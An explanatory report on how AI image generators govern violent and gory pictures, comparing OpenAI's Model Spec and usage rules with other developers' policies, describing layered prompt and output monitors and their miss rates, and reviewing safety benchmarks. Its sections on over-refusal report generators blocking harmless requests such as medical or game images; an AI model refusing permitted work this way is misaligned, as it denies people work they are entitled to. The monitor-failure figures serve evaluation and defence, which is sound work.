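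The exceptions for gore are generous compared with the rule on dangerous information, which bars the model from giving detailed instructions for making a drug or a weapon even for historical or educational reasons. This difference makes sense because a terrorist could use a bomb recipe written for a student, while a picture of a wound doesn't give anyone the means to injure someone.

The rule doesn't define "extreme". OpenAI tests its image models on violence and gore as a separate category, so it presumably has a more detailed internal definition. The Model Spec also gives no example about gore. In the two examples below the rule, the model should write an erotic story set on a train without explicit detail and answer a question about sex. These examples suggest that the model should offer a milder version when the context doesn't justify the full one, but an example about a war wound or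 a horror poster would have been more helpful.

The word "artistic" causes more trouble. If it includes all fiction and illustration, it covers the horror poster and most other requests for gore, and the ban applies mainly to people who ask for a mutilated body without giving a reason. Limiting it to serious art would require the model to judge artistic merit again. The broad reading is better, but it favors users who know to mention a purpose. An experienced user adds "for my graphic novel" out of habit, while a nurse who types "gunshot wound, thigh, labelled" may get a refusal. The model should therefore also treat clues in the request, such as the word "labelled", as evidence of purpose.

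An image generator could also ask users about their intentions, but OpenAI restricts this. Under its rule on illegal activities, the model should never ask about intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. When intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should usually assume the best and help. Not asking about intentions is sensible for pictures too, since a dishonest user will lie. The generator can still ask what the picture should show.

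The gore rule also doesn't distinguish drawings from photorealistic pictures, so it would treat an engraving of a beheading the same as a convincing fake photograph of one. It wouldn't apply to request A if the bodies in the street had no visible wounds, so OpenAI has to deal with that kind of picture through its rules on deception.

### The new Model Spec of October 2026

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to judge situations that their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also changed some defaults and removed much of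 its detailed guidance on style.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, with the same red lines. A big change in the treatment of gore is therefore unlikely, but the wording discussed above is from October 2025.

The addition most relevant to violent pictures is a subsection on considering context carefully. According to Newsroom America, it explains how the model should use earlier conversations, stored memories and other evidence to work out what a person wants. Mowshowitz adds that the model shouldn't draw overly broad conclusions from this history, let it override the details of a request, or reveal private information.

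A user's conversation history gives a generator more to go on than a one-line prompt. A user who has spent a month asking about tourniquets and blood loss is probably telling the truth about training medics. One who spends the evening complaining about a former partner, then uploads a photograph and asks for bruises, deserves more suspicion than the prompt alone would suggest. Inventing a month of conversations takes more work than typing "for medical training", though a patient liar could do it. New users, and people who turn off memory to protect their privacy, have no history to help them, and the generator shouldn't treat its absence as grounds for suspicion.

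Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. The 2025 version had no examples for gore, so even an easy one would have been an improvement.

### Pictures that the user supplies

Users sometimes want a generator to change an existing violent picture. The 2025 Model Spec makes an exception for transforming material that the user has directly provided, through tasks such as translating, summarising and reformatting, even if the model couldn't normally produce that material. OpenAI's reasons are that changing the form of material the user already has adds little risk, and that many simpler tools can do the same job. There are also legitimate needs for it, such as sorting disturbing material for content moderation.

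Under this exception, the model may use only what the user provided, and may not add disallowed content or fill in missing parts. Giving a web address or a title doesn't count as providing the content, so naming a famous atrocity photograph wouldn't entitle a user to a copy. OpenAI's other policies still apply.

OpenAI's examples, a German translation of a question about cannabis and a list of names and phone numbers from an alumni directory, are both text, so it isn't obvious how the exception applies to pictures. Cropping a photograph of a wound, brightening it or turning it into a black-and-white outline uses only what the photograph shows. Adding bruises to a face creates new content, so the exception doesn't cover request F. Sharpening is harder to classify. It resembles correcting grammar, but it adds detail that the camera didn't record, and OpenAI says the model shouldn't infer missing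 parts.

The reasoning behind the exception also fails for one common kind of edit, which is making a picture more realistic. Suppose a user uploads a charcoal drawing of bodies in a street in Kyiv and asks for a photorealistic version. The user already has the scene, the bodies and the gore, but the edit would make them look like proof of a real event. Turning a photograph into a drawing usually makes it less deceptive. A developer could therefore allow edits that reduce realism or detail and look much more closely at edits that increase them.

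These questions will come up more often as editing gets easier. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company released GPT-Image-2.6 on 4 November and added editing guided by marks that users make on a picture. A user can now circle an arm instead of having to describe it.

The section on transformations says that the policies on sensitive content, which include gore, have no exception for a "good cause". This seems to contradict the gore rule, which allows gore in scientific and historical contexts. The sentence is probably only about transformations. If so, it means that a user who uploads a gory picture, even for a good reason, can't use the exception for transformations to get new material that OpenAI would otherwise refuse. A picture that qualifies as medical or historical doesn't need that exception, because the gore rule already allows it. OpenAI should still reword the sentence,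 because a cautious reader could think it cancels the exceptions that trauma trainers and history teachers need.

### Rules about use

OpenAI's other rules mostly cover how people use its products. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid threats, harassment, support for terrorism and deceit, but contain no rule against depicting gore. *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (22 July 2025) applied the company's general rules to pictures and to Sora. The three documents differ on the points that matter most for violent images.

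| | Model Spec (October 2025) | Image and video rules (July 2025) | Usage policies (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | Bars extreme gore outside suitable contexts | Kept realistic graphic violence out of the public Sora feed | No rule on depicting it for adults |
| Realism | No distinction in the gore rule | Barred misleading people or hiding the use of AI | Bar deceit and impersonation |
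| Real people | Discourages abuse of individuals, though users can sometimes lift this default | Barred editing pictures of real people without their explicit consent | Bar threats, harassment and some uses of a likeness without consent |
| Exceptions | Science, history, news, art and similar contexts; transformations | None for gore | Case by case, for partners OpenAI approves |
| Minors | OpenAI can vary the rule by age | Barred giving minors age-inappropriate content | Bar exposing minors to graphic violence |

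The consent rule in the July 2025 document directly covers request F. Read literally, though, it is far too broad, because it would also stop a user from brightening a holiday photograph with a stranger in the background. The usage policies more narrowly forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", which covers a convincing photograph of a beating but perhaps not an obvious cartoon of one. The rule against threats covers the cartoon if it is meant to frighten the person.

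The rule for the Sora feed illustrates the difference between making a picture and publishing it. OpenAI removed realistic graphic violence from the feed to suit broad audiences, but the document did not ban generating it. A user could in principle make a gory film scene and keep it private. The rule is now of historical interest, since OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) states that Sora has been unavailable since 26 April 2026.

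Rules about use are hard to apply when an image is requested, because most of the use happens later. OpenAI can forbid deceit, but when it receives request A, it has only a description of bodies in a street. OpenAI concedes in the Model Spec that many harmful uses, such as scams, are hard to prevent through the model's behaviour because they depend on what people do with the result. It relies partly on monitoring and on penalties for users, which can stop someone from making a second fake photograph but come too late to prevent the first.

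### How other developers have written their rules

Developers have combined rules about content and rules about purpose in different ways. Adobe's early guidelines for its generative tools banned graphic violence and gore, with no exception for medicine or history. Midjourney's community guidelines in 2023 also banned gore outright. Such rules are easy to explain to users, and because they depend only on content, a program can apply them by checking the finished image. Their drawback is that a surgeon who needs a gory image for work is refused along with someone who wants it for sadistic pleasure.

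In August 2022, the licence for Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download, had no clause on gore. It prohibited particular uses, such as harassing people, exploiting minors, and spreading false information to harm others. These prohibitions are sensible, but the licence can't physically prevent anyone from violating them, and someone running the model at home could break every clause without the developer finding out.

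Google used both kinds of rule. Its December 2024 policy prohibited using its AI to facilitate violence, but allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. Its guidelines for the Gemini app barred shocking or gratuitous violence without appropriate context. "Gratuitous" is a better word than OpenAI's "extreme", because whether violence is gratuitous depends on the picture's purpose.

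In China, the government sets many of the rules. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public there have had to follow national measures that list violence and obscenity among the content prohibited by law. The article containing this list has no exception for history or medicine. The government probably did not intend to ban all depictions of violence, since Chinese cinemas show plenty of battles. But a company that fears a penalty has good reason to interpret "violence" broadly, so its users may face stricter rules than the law requires.

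A developer can use different designs for different kinds of picture. Rules based on content work well when a picture would be harmful whatever its purpose, as with a sexualised picture of a child. Rules based on purpose work better for gore, because the same picture of an open wound can be used to train a medic or to threaten someone. For a real person's face, the most important fact is whether that person consented, which a developer can't tell from the picture or the user's purpose.

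### Request C: a gunshot wound for medical training

The three kinds of rule give three different results for request C, which asks for a realistic thigh wound with the torn tissue visible.

Under Adobe's early guidelines, the generator should refuse to depict a wound with torn tissue, even to train medics, because the image is graphic. The Stable Diffusion licence permits the picture, since training medics isn't a prohibited use. It would also permit the picture with no stated purpose, as long as the user didn't do something forbidden with it. Under OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, the answer depends on context. The wound may not count as extreme gore, and if it does, OpenAI allows it in some settings, including medical training.

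OpenAI's rule gives the best result of the three, although the generator cannot verify the user's stated purpose. If the user is lying, the most likely result is a gory picture of an invented leg. More seriously, someone who was never shot could use a realistic image of a wound to support a false insurance claim or an appeal for money. Someone could also post it online as the injury of a particular soldier or protester.

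The generator can reduce that risk without making the picture less useful. A close view of the thigh against a plain surgical drape looks like a textbook illustration and is less likely to pass for a news photo than a blood-soaked leg on a pavement. The trainee needs to see the torn muscle and the source of the bleeding. A screaming face, a uniform or a street sign would add nothing to the lesson and would make the picture easier to use for deception, so the generator should leave them out unless the exercise requires them.

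Accuracy is a bigger problem for an honest user. A generator can produce a wound that looks convincing but is anatomically wrong, such as one spurting arterial blood where no large artery runs. The error would hardly matter in a horror film, but a trainee who learned from the picture might press on the wrong place. The generator should ask which injury the lesson covers, such as bleeding from the femoral artery or damage to muscle alone, and tell the user that a clinician must check the image before anyone learns from it.

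Real clinical photographs don't have this problem, because they show real wounds, and a trainer who has a suitable one should normally use it. But hospitals need patients' permission to share them, and a patient in shock can't give it at the time. Existing collections may also lack the injury or skin tone that a course needs. A generated image of an injured leg doesn't expose a patient, and the trainer can ask for the same wound on several skin tones, since bruising and blood loss look different on each.

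The generator should make the picture for an adult user, whether or not the account belongs to a hospital. It shouldn't add the wound to an uploaded photograph of a real person without good evidence that the person agrees. Trainers sometimes want this for exercises in which a volunteer plays the casualty, but they can put stage make-up on the volunteer's leg instead.

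## How systems tell one context from another, and how often they fail

A rule that allows gory pictures for medical training helps the trainer in request C only if a program detects that the exception applies. Employees don't read most requests, so classifiers and language models make the decision. They can let through a picture that the policy forbids. They can also block a request that the policy allows, which researchers call over-refusal. OpenAI publishes figures for the first kind of mistake but not for over-refusal.

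### Request C passes through three checks

OpenAI describes three checks for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which it released in September 2026. Suppose a user asks for a realistic image of a gunshot wound to the thigh, with the torn tissue visible, to train medical staff.

First, a language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies. "Torn tissue" suggests gore, while "train medical staff" suggests the medical exception. If the model classifies the request as a violation, the system refuses it before it reaches the image generator.

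Next, a separate model, the monitor, checks all the text and pictures that go into the generator. Request C has no uploaded picture, so there is little new to check. This step matters more for request F, the edit that shows a named person beaten. The uploaded photograph and an instruction to draw bruises are each harmless alone, so OpenAI analyses them together.

Finally, the monitor checks the finished picture before the user sees it. Only this check can catch details that the generator added without being asked, such as a second victim or a severed foot. If the picture shows exactly the wound the user described, the monitor has to assess again whether the medical exception applies.

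A legitimate request has to pass all three checks, so small error rates add up. If each check wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate requests, and the errors were independent, the system would block about 3% of them.

OpenAI trained the monitor to reason about its content policies and the intent behind a request. This should help the monitor distinguish a medic from someone who enjoys gore, but it can infer intent only from what the user has written or uploaded.

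### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested the whole system, checks included, with prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures. ChatGPT Images 2.5 has two models, Sunburst and Flare, and OpenAI compared both with the previous version. These are the results for violence and gore:

| System | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5, Sunburst | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
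| Images 2.5, Flare | 85.9% | 12.2% | 1.93% |
| Images 2.0 | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% |

These figures come from adversarial prompts, so they don't measure how often ordinary users see forbidden gore. That rate is probably much lower, since most people don't ask for it.

OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between Sunburst and Images 2.0 in unsafe pictures shown, for violence or any other policy. On violence prompts, Sunburst appears to let through a third as many unsafe pictures as Images 2.0. OpenAI doesn't give the number of violence prompts, but the percentages fit a set of 467, which would mean Sunburst showed 3 unsafe pictures and Images 2.0 showed 9. A difference that small could easily be chance.

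The figures for extremism, the category closest to request E's heroic poster of a mass murderer, are even harder to interpret. Neither new model showed an unsafe picture, but the test appears to have used only 39 prompts, judging by the percentages. A system with a true failure rate of 2% would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on such a test.

It is also unclear how useful the "safe" pictures were. If a user asks for a mutilated corpse, a picture of a person asleep counts as safe, but so does a frightening, less graphic horror poster, which might be just what the user needed.

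The largest gap is that OpenAI doesn't report testing the checks on legitimate requests from nurses, teachers and horror fans. Without such a test, we can't tell how well the checks recognise context, because a system that blocked every request would never show an unsafe picture and would get a perfect score in the last column.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 gives more detail on how the checks work together, though only for all policies combined. In the standard mode, 685 of 3,112 generated pictures broke the rules. The check on the prompt caught 529 of these and the check on the picture caught 598. Together they caught 658 and missed 27. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 20, so each check catches most of what the other misses.

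These results also show why a catch rate can mislead. In the slower "thinking" mode, which OpenAI trained to turn harmful requests into safe ones, the checks caught only 87.5% of forbidden pictures, compared with 96.1% in the standard mode. But the thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden pictures, so in both modes an unsafe picture got past the checks in slightly under 1% of cases.

OpenAI limits its findings for Images 2.5 to the models and safeguards it tested, so they may not hold for the newer GPT-Image-2.6.

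### Benchmarks disagree about what is unsafe

Someone has to label each prompt or picture as safe or unsafe before a safety check can be scored. For violent pictures, the person labeling them has then largely decided which contexts are acceptable.

For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assembled 6,432 prompts they considered risky. They based their categories on the policies of seven companies and image services, then had people check that the prompts produced the risky content. Their category for blood covers any picture that shows it, including medical and anatomical ones. One of their standard reasons for labelling a picture risky is that blood is clearly visible "regardless of context". By that standard, a picture made for request C would be labelled risky, however good the reason for the request.

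Zhang and colleagues tested eight models that anyone can download, generating two pictures per prompt. The share of prompts about blood that produced at least one risky picture ranged from 67.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early model, to 94.6% for HiDream, a recent one. The researchers conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier, partly because they follow instructions better. That is a concern for threats and fakes, but a model also scores worse on this measure when it gets better at drawing a wound that a medical trainer asked for.

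The same label makes simple filters look better than they are. When Zhang and colleagues added a list of forbidden words to Stable Diffusion 1.4, the rate for blood fell from 67.6% to 11.6%. The list had an advantage because they took its words from the prompts they tested it on. More importantly, the test defined every prompt as risky, so blocking "blood" everywhere never counted as a mistake. In real use, the list would also block a request for a blood drive poster.

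Other researchers also ignore fictional context when they label violence. *Conditioned Activation Transport for T2I Safety Steering* (2026) includes an elf warrior with a gashed cheek and daggers dripping with orc blood among its unsafe prompts, though many fantasy novels have covers that are nearly as graphic.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) took more account of context. For each category, it listed what a model should not produce and what it may, to avoid penalising models for fulfilling harmless requests. For example, a model shouldn't show gory injuries for shock but may show them neutrally for medicine or education when strictly necessary, so Request C would probably be allowed.

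Their rule on less graphic violence is oddly stricter. It bars showing assault, threats or people brandishing weapons, even without gore, and its list of permitted content has no exception for history. Read literally, it would rule out request B, the drawing of a massacre for a school lesson, although Lee and colleagues say elsewhere that documentary and educational depictions can be acceptable.

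The benchmark has 6,802 test cases, covering both text and pictures. Three AI models judged the results, and their ratings closely matched those of human reviewers. When GPT-5 received a written request for a picture, it produced a harmful one in 26.4% of cases, compared with 44.0% for Gemini 2.5. When the request was for a written answer, GPT-5's rate was 6.2%. The gap suggests that developers had done more to prevent harmful text than harmful pictures, though these systems are now more than a year old.

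These percentages cover all types of harm. Lee and colleagues report that the models did particularly badly on violence between people. That category has the strict rule against any assault, so some of those failures may be pictures that a reasonable developer would allow.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) judges a picture by what it helps someone do. One example is a cheerful cartoon poster that contains no gore but gives dangerous advice about medicines, which a child could follow. The benchmark's 669 prompts cover five harmful functions, including fabricating evidence and presenting harmful messages persuasively. At least four of five human reviewers had to approve each prompt.

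The 11 generators tested refused an average of 2.45% of these requests. GPT Image 2 refused the most, at 5.38%. The pictures scored an average of 4.46 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how fully they achieved the harmful aim. Most of these requests weren't for violent scenes, so the figures don't give a failure rate for requests A or E, but they suggest that generators are poor at recognising a harmful purpose when the picture looks ordinary, as a bloodless portrait of a killer as a saint would.

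The choice of label would change the verdict on most of the test requests. The table below gives a plausible reading of the three sets of definitions.

| Request | Judged by visible content | Judged by presentation | Judged by what it helps someone do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fake news photograph of bodies | Unsafe, because it shows corpses | Unsafe, because it fabricates an event | Unsafe, because it could serve as false evidence |
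| B: drawing of a massacre | Unsafe | Unclear | Safe |
| C: wound for medical training | Unsafe | Safe if neutral and necessary | Safe |
| D: horror poster | Unsafe | Unsafe if the gore is there to shock | Safe |
| E: mass murderer as a hero | Safe if there is no weapon | Unsafe, because it glorifies harm | Unsafe, because it promotes a killer |
| F: real person beaten | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe, because it could serve to harass |

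The last column comes closest to the decisions reached so far on these requests, but it is the hardest to apply. Zhu and colleagues tested safety classifiers on 500 harmful pictures and 200 harmless ones of the same kinds, such as diagrams and records. The existing classifiers caught between 1.6% and 44.0% of the harmful pictures. Even one sentence of context can make a large difference. Llama Guard 4, one of these classifiers, caught 14.6% from the picture alone and 43.0% when it also received the prompt.

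The researchers then built a check that breaks the decision into smaller questions. For each harmful function, it looks for relevant content, real potential for harm, and a way for the picture to support that harm. It makes an exception when context neutralises the danger. With this check, GPT-5.4 caught 90.8% of the harmful pictures, compared with 62.6% when it used a general safety policy. Neither version flagged any of the 200 harmless pictures.

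That result is promising, but the people who designed the check also designed the test, and the harmless pictures may have been easy to recognise. The check also used only the picture, so any context showing that the picture was harmless had to be visible in it. A wound on a surgical drape with anatomical labels would meet that condition, but a film designer's equally legitimate reference picture of the same wound might not.

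### Violence that nobody requested

Image generators sometimes produce violent pictures from harmless prompts. For *Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), students at universities in Ghana, Nigeria and two parts of India collected more than 26,000 examples of image generators failing. One prompt described a girl whose eyes had turned red from crying, and the picture showed blood flowing from them. Another asked for people in Kashmir throwing objects. The picture showed them with stones and guns, which the researchers attribute to stereotypes about the region.

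The students were looking for failures and used older models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Imagen 2, so the collection can't show how often this happens now. But it shows why a developer needs to check the finished picture, since nothing in the request about the crying girl would justify a refusal.

That final check can be weak too. When Rastogi and colleagues ran the students' pictures through ShieldGemma 2, a safety classifier from Google, it passed 48.81% of those the students had labelled violent or graphic. Some students may have applied a broader definition of violence than the classifier's, but the mismatch is too large for a developer to rely on either the students' labels or the classifier alone.

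When a generator adds violence by mistake, blocking the picture keeps the violence from the user but also leaves them with nothing for a harmless request. The system should try again with different starting noise, and perhaps with an instruction to leave out the blood. If it only reports a policy violation, the user may think they did something wrong.

### Legitimate requests that generators refused

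The best available evidence on over-refusal comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OVERT*. They used a language model to write thousands of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a Minecraft tutorial on destroying buildings with fireworks. They then wrote a harmful counterpart to many of these prompts, and measured how often five systems refused each kind. These are the results for violence:

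| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| DALL·E 3, for software developers | 15.0% | 53.5% |
| DALL·E 3, in ChatGPT | 34.0% | 69.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 86.5% | 97.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.5% | 1.5% |

FLUX1.1 Pro refused more harmful prompts than any other system, but it also refused most of the harmless ones. At that setting, it barely distinguished between the two. Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused almost nothing. The developer version of DALL·E 3 distinguished best between harmful and harmless prompts, refusing the harmful ones more than three times as often.

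A stricter setting can block more harmless prompts as well as more harmful ones. The version of DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT refused about 16 more of every 100 harmful prompts than the version for developers, and about 19 more of every 100 harmless ones. Cheng and colleagues suspect that OpenAI used the same filters in both but made them stricter for the general public.

Across all nine categories, systems that were better at avoiding harmful pictures also tended to refuse more harmless requests. This doesn't prove the trade-off is unavoidable, because a check that distinguished contexts more accurately could reduce both harmful pictures and refusals of harmless requests. Moving the threshold of an existing check normally reduces one but increases the other.

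These figures exaggerate how often ordinary users met a refusal. The researchers kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon, tended to refuse, and for violence they asked for exaggerated language. The systems are also old. The table is better evidence of how filters fail than of current refusal rates.

In the category of illegal activities, DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT and FLUX1.1 Pro refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. They refused a video game scene about planning heroin smuggling routes but accepted a realistic scene of smugglers planning them. The mention of a game should have made the request more acceptable. Either the filters didn't account for it, or they reacted to some other difference in wording.

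Over-refusal can also affect some groups more than others. Rastogi and colleagues tested prompts that mix English with local languages, as many people do when they speak. Perspective API, a program that detects toxic language, flagged 4.97% of these prompts but passed them once the researchers had translated them fully into English. One asked for a man holding "igiya", the Hausa word for rope. Someone who mixes Hausa and English could therefore be refused an image that an English speaker would get.

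Developers could rewrite borderline requests instead of refusing them. Cheng and colleagues tried this with harmless prompts about sex and illegal activities, and refusals generally fell. But the rewritten prompts about illegal activities kept their original meaning only 44.0% of the time. Rewriting could also change the meaning of requests for violent images. If a teacher asks for soldiers attacking a camp and the system rewrites this as "soldiers visiting a camp", the pupils get a safe but inaccurate picture. Developers should tell users when and how the system has changed a request.

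An explanation also helps when the system refuses. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 could decline requests for text in words, but refused requests for pictures only by blocking the whole request. A nurse who learns that the problem was the patient's face can ask for the leg alone, whereas one who gets only an error message may give up.

### What no check can find out

A better classifier can detect a labelled diagram, a real city's name or an uploaded face, but not what the user will do with the picture. Two people could type request C word for word, receive identical pictures, and use one in a first-aid class and the other in a false insurance claim. No amount of training would let a classifier tell the two apart when they make the request, because it would have the same information about both.

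Users can state a purpose, but they can easily invent one. If a developer always accepted "for medical training", everyone who wanted gore would add the phrase, and it would soon stop being evidence of anything. But never accepting it would hurt honest trainers. The phrase is most useful when the rest of the request fits it. A trainer might specify the artery, the angle and the stage of treatment. Someone who just wants gore has little reason to include such details, though a determined liar can look them up.

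People also try to evade safeguards deliberately, and Zhang and colleagues found that some attempts succeeded even against four filters working together.

A developer can learn more by checking facts about the user as well as the request. Three such checks would help with violent pictures, though none reveals what a particular picture is for.

Age checks are most relevant to request D, the horror poster, where the user's age matters more than whether the film exists, because an adult may reasonably want gore for its own sake. Asking for an identity document would reduce privacy by creating a record that links a person's name to their taste in horror, and it would exclude adults who don't have one. Estimating age from a face or from behaviour is less intrusive but would misjudge some people near the age limit. Neither method would stop an adult who wants to threaten a former partner.

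Verified professional access works better for request C because it makes lying risky. A user who misused a hospital account could lose it and perhaps a job. But verification only confirms who somebody is, and a paramedic can misuse a picture like anyone else. Verified users should therefore be allowed to do more with pictures of invented patients, but they should still need consent to depict a real person.

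Account history is most useful when the pattern matters more than any single picture. One request to add a bruise to a face could come from a make-up artist, but twenty edits in a week that add injuries to pictures of the same woman are much more worrying. For biological risks, OpenAI combines automated detection with human reviewers and sometimes suspends accounts when it finds a continuing pattern of misuse. A similar system could look for repeated attempts to add injuries to the same uploaded face.

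Judging users by their past requests can also penalize innocent people. A crime novelist might request more pictures of corpses than a harasser does, so the developer should look for signs of a target, such as a repeated face or name, and not just count violent requests. Even then, the method only works after several attempts, and the first picture can badly frighten a person.

### An illustrative million requests

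Even an accurate check can make more wrong blocks than right ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that a generator receives one million requests and 1% of them break the rules. If the checks catch 95% of these and wrongly block 2% of the rest, they make 9,500 right blocks and 19,800 wrong ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden requests | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Legitimate requests | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |

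The system blocks 29,300 requests, but only 9,500 of them, about a third, are forbidden. Although it catches nearly all the forbidden requests, legitimate requests are so much more common that the 2% it blocks by mistake outnumber the correct blocks.

Catching more forbidden requests would hardly change the share of blocks that are correct. If the checks caught 99% of forbidden requests instead of 95%, and still wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate ones, a third of the blocks would be correct. Reducing wrongful blocks helps far more. If the system wrongly blocked only 0.5% of legitimate requests, about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct.

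A stricter check usually catches more forbidden requests but also wrongly blocks more legitimate ones. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99% of forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 4% of legitimate ones. It stops 400 more forbidden pictures and blocks 19,800 more legitimate requests, or about 50 extra wrongful refusals for each additional forbidden picture stopped.

Whether it is worth refusing fifty acceptable requests to block one more forbidden picture depends on the picture. Fifty people who can't make a joke about a friend losing a boxing match lose little compared with a woman who is sent a realistic picture of her own murder. Refusing fifty horror posters also does little harm, but the extra picture blocked would probably have been another gory poster that harmed nobody. A developer should therefore use a much stricter threshold for uploaded photographs of real people than for invented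 victims. A single threshold for all violence would be too lax for threats or too strict for fiction, and quite possibly both.

A developer's review of its own refusals can be small. By examining 400 blocked requests chosen at random, reviewers could estimate the share blocked by mistake to within about five percentage points. They would need to do this separately for different kinds of request, because a low overall error rate could hide a filter that turns away most nurses. They would still be unsure about some requests like C, because they would have no more information about the user's real purpose than the software had.
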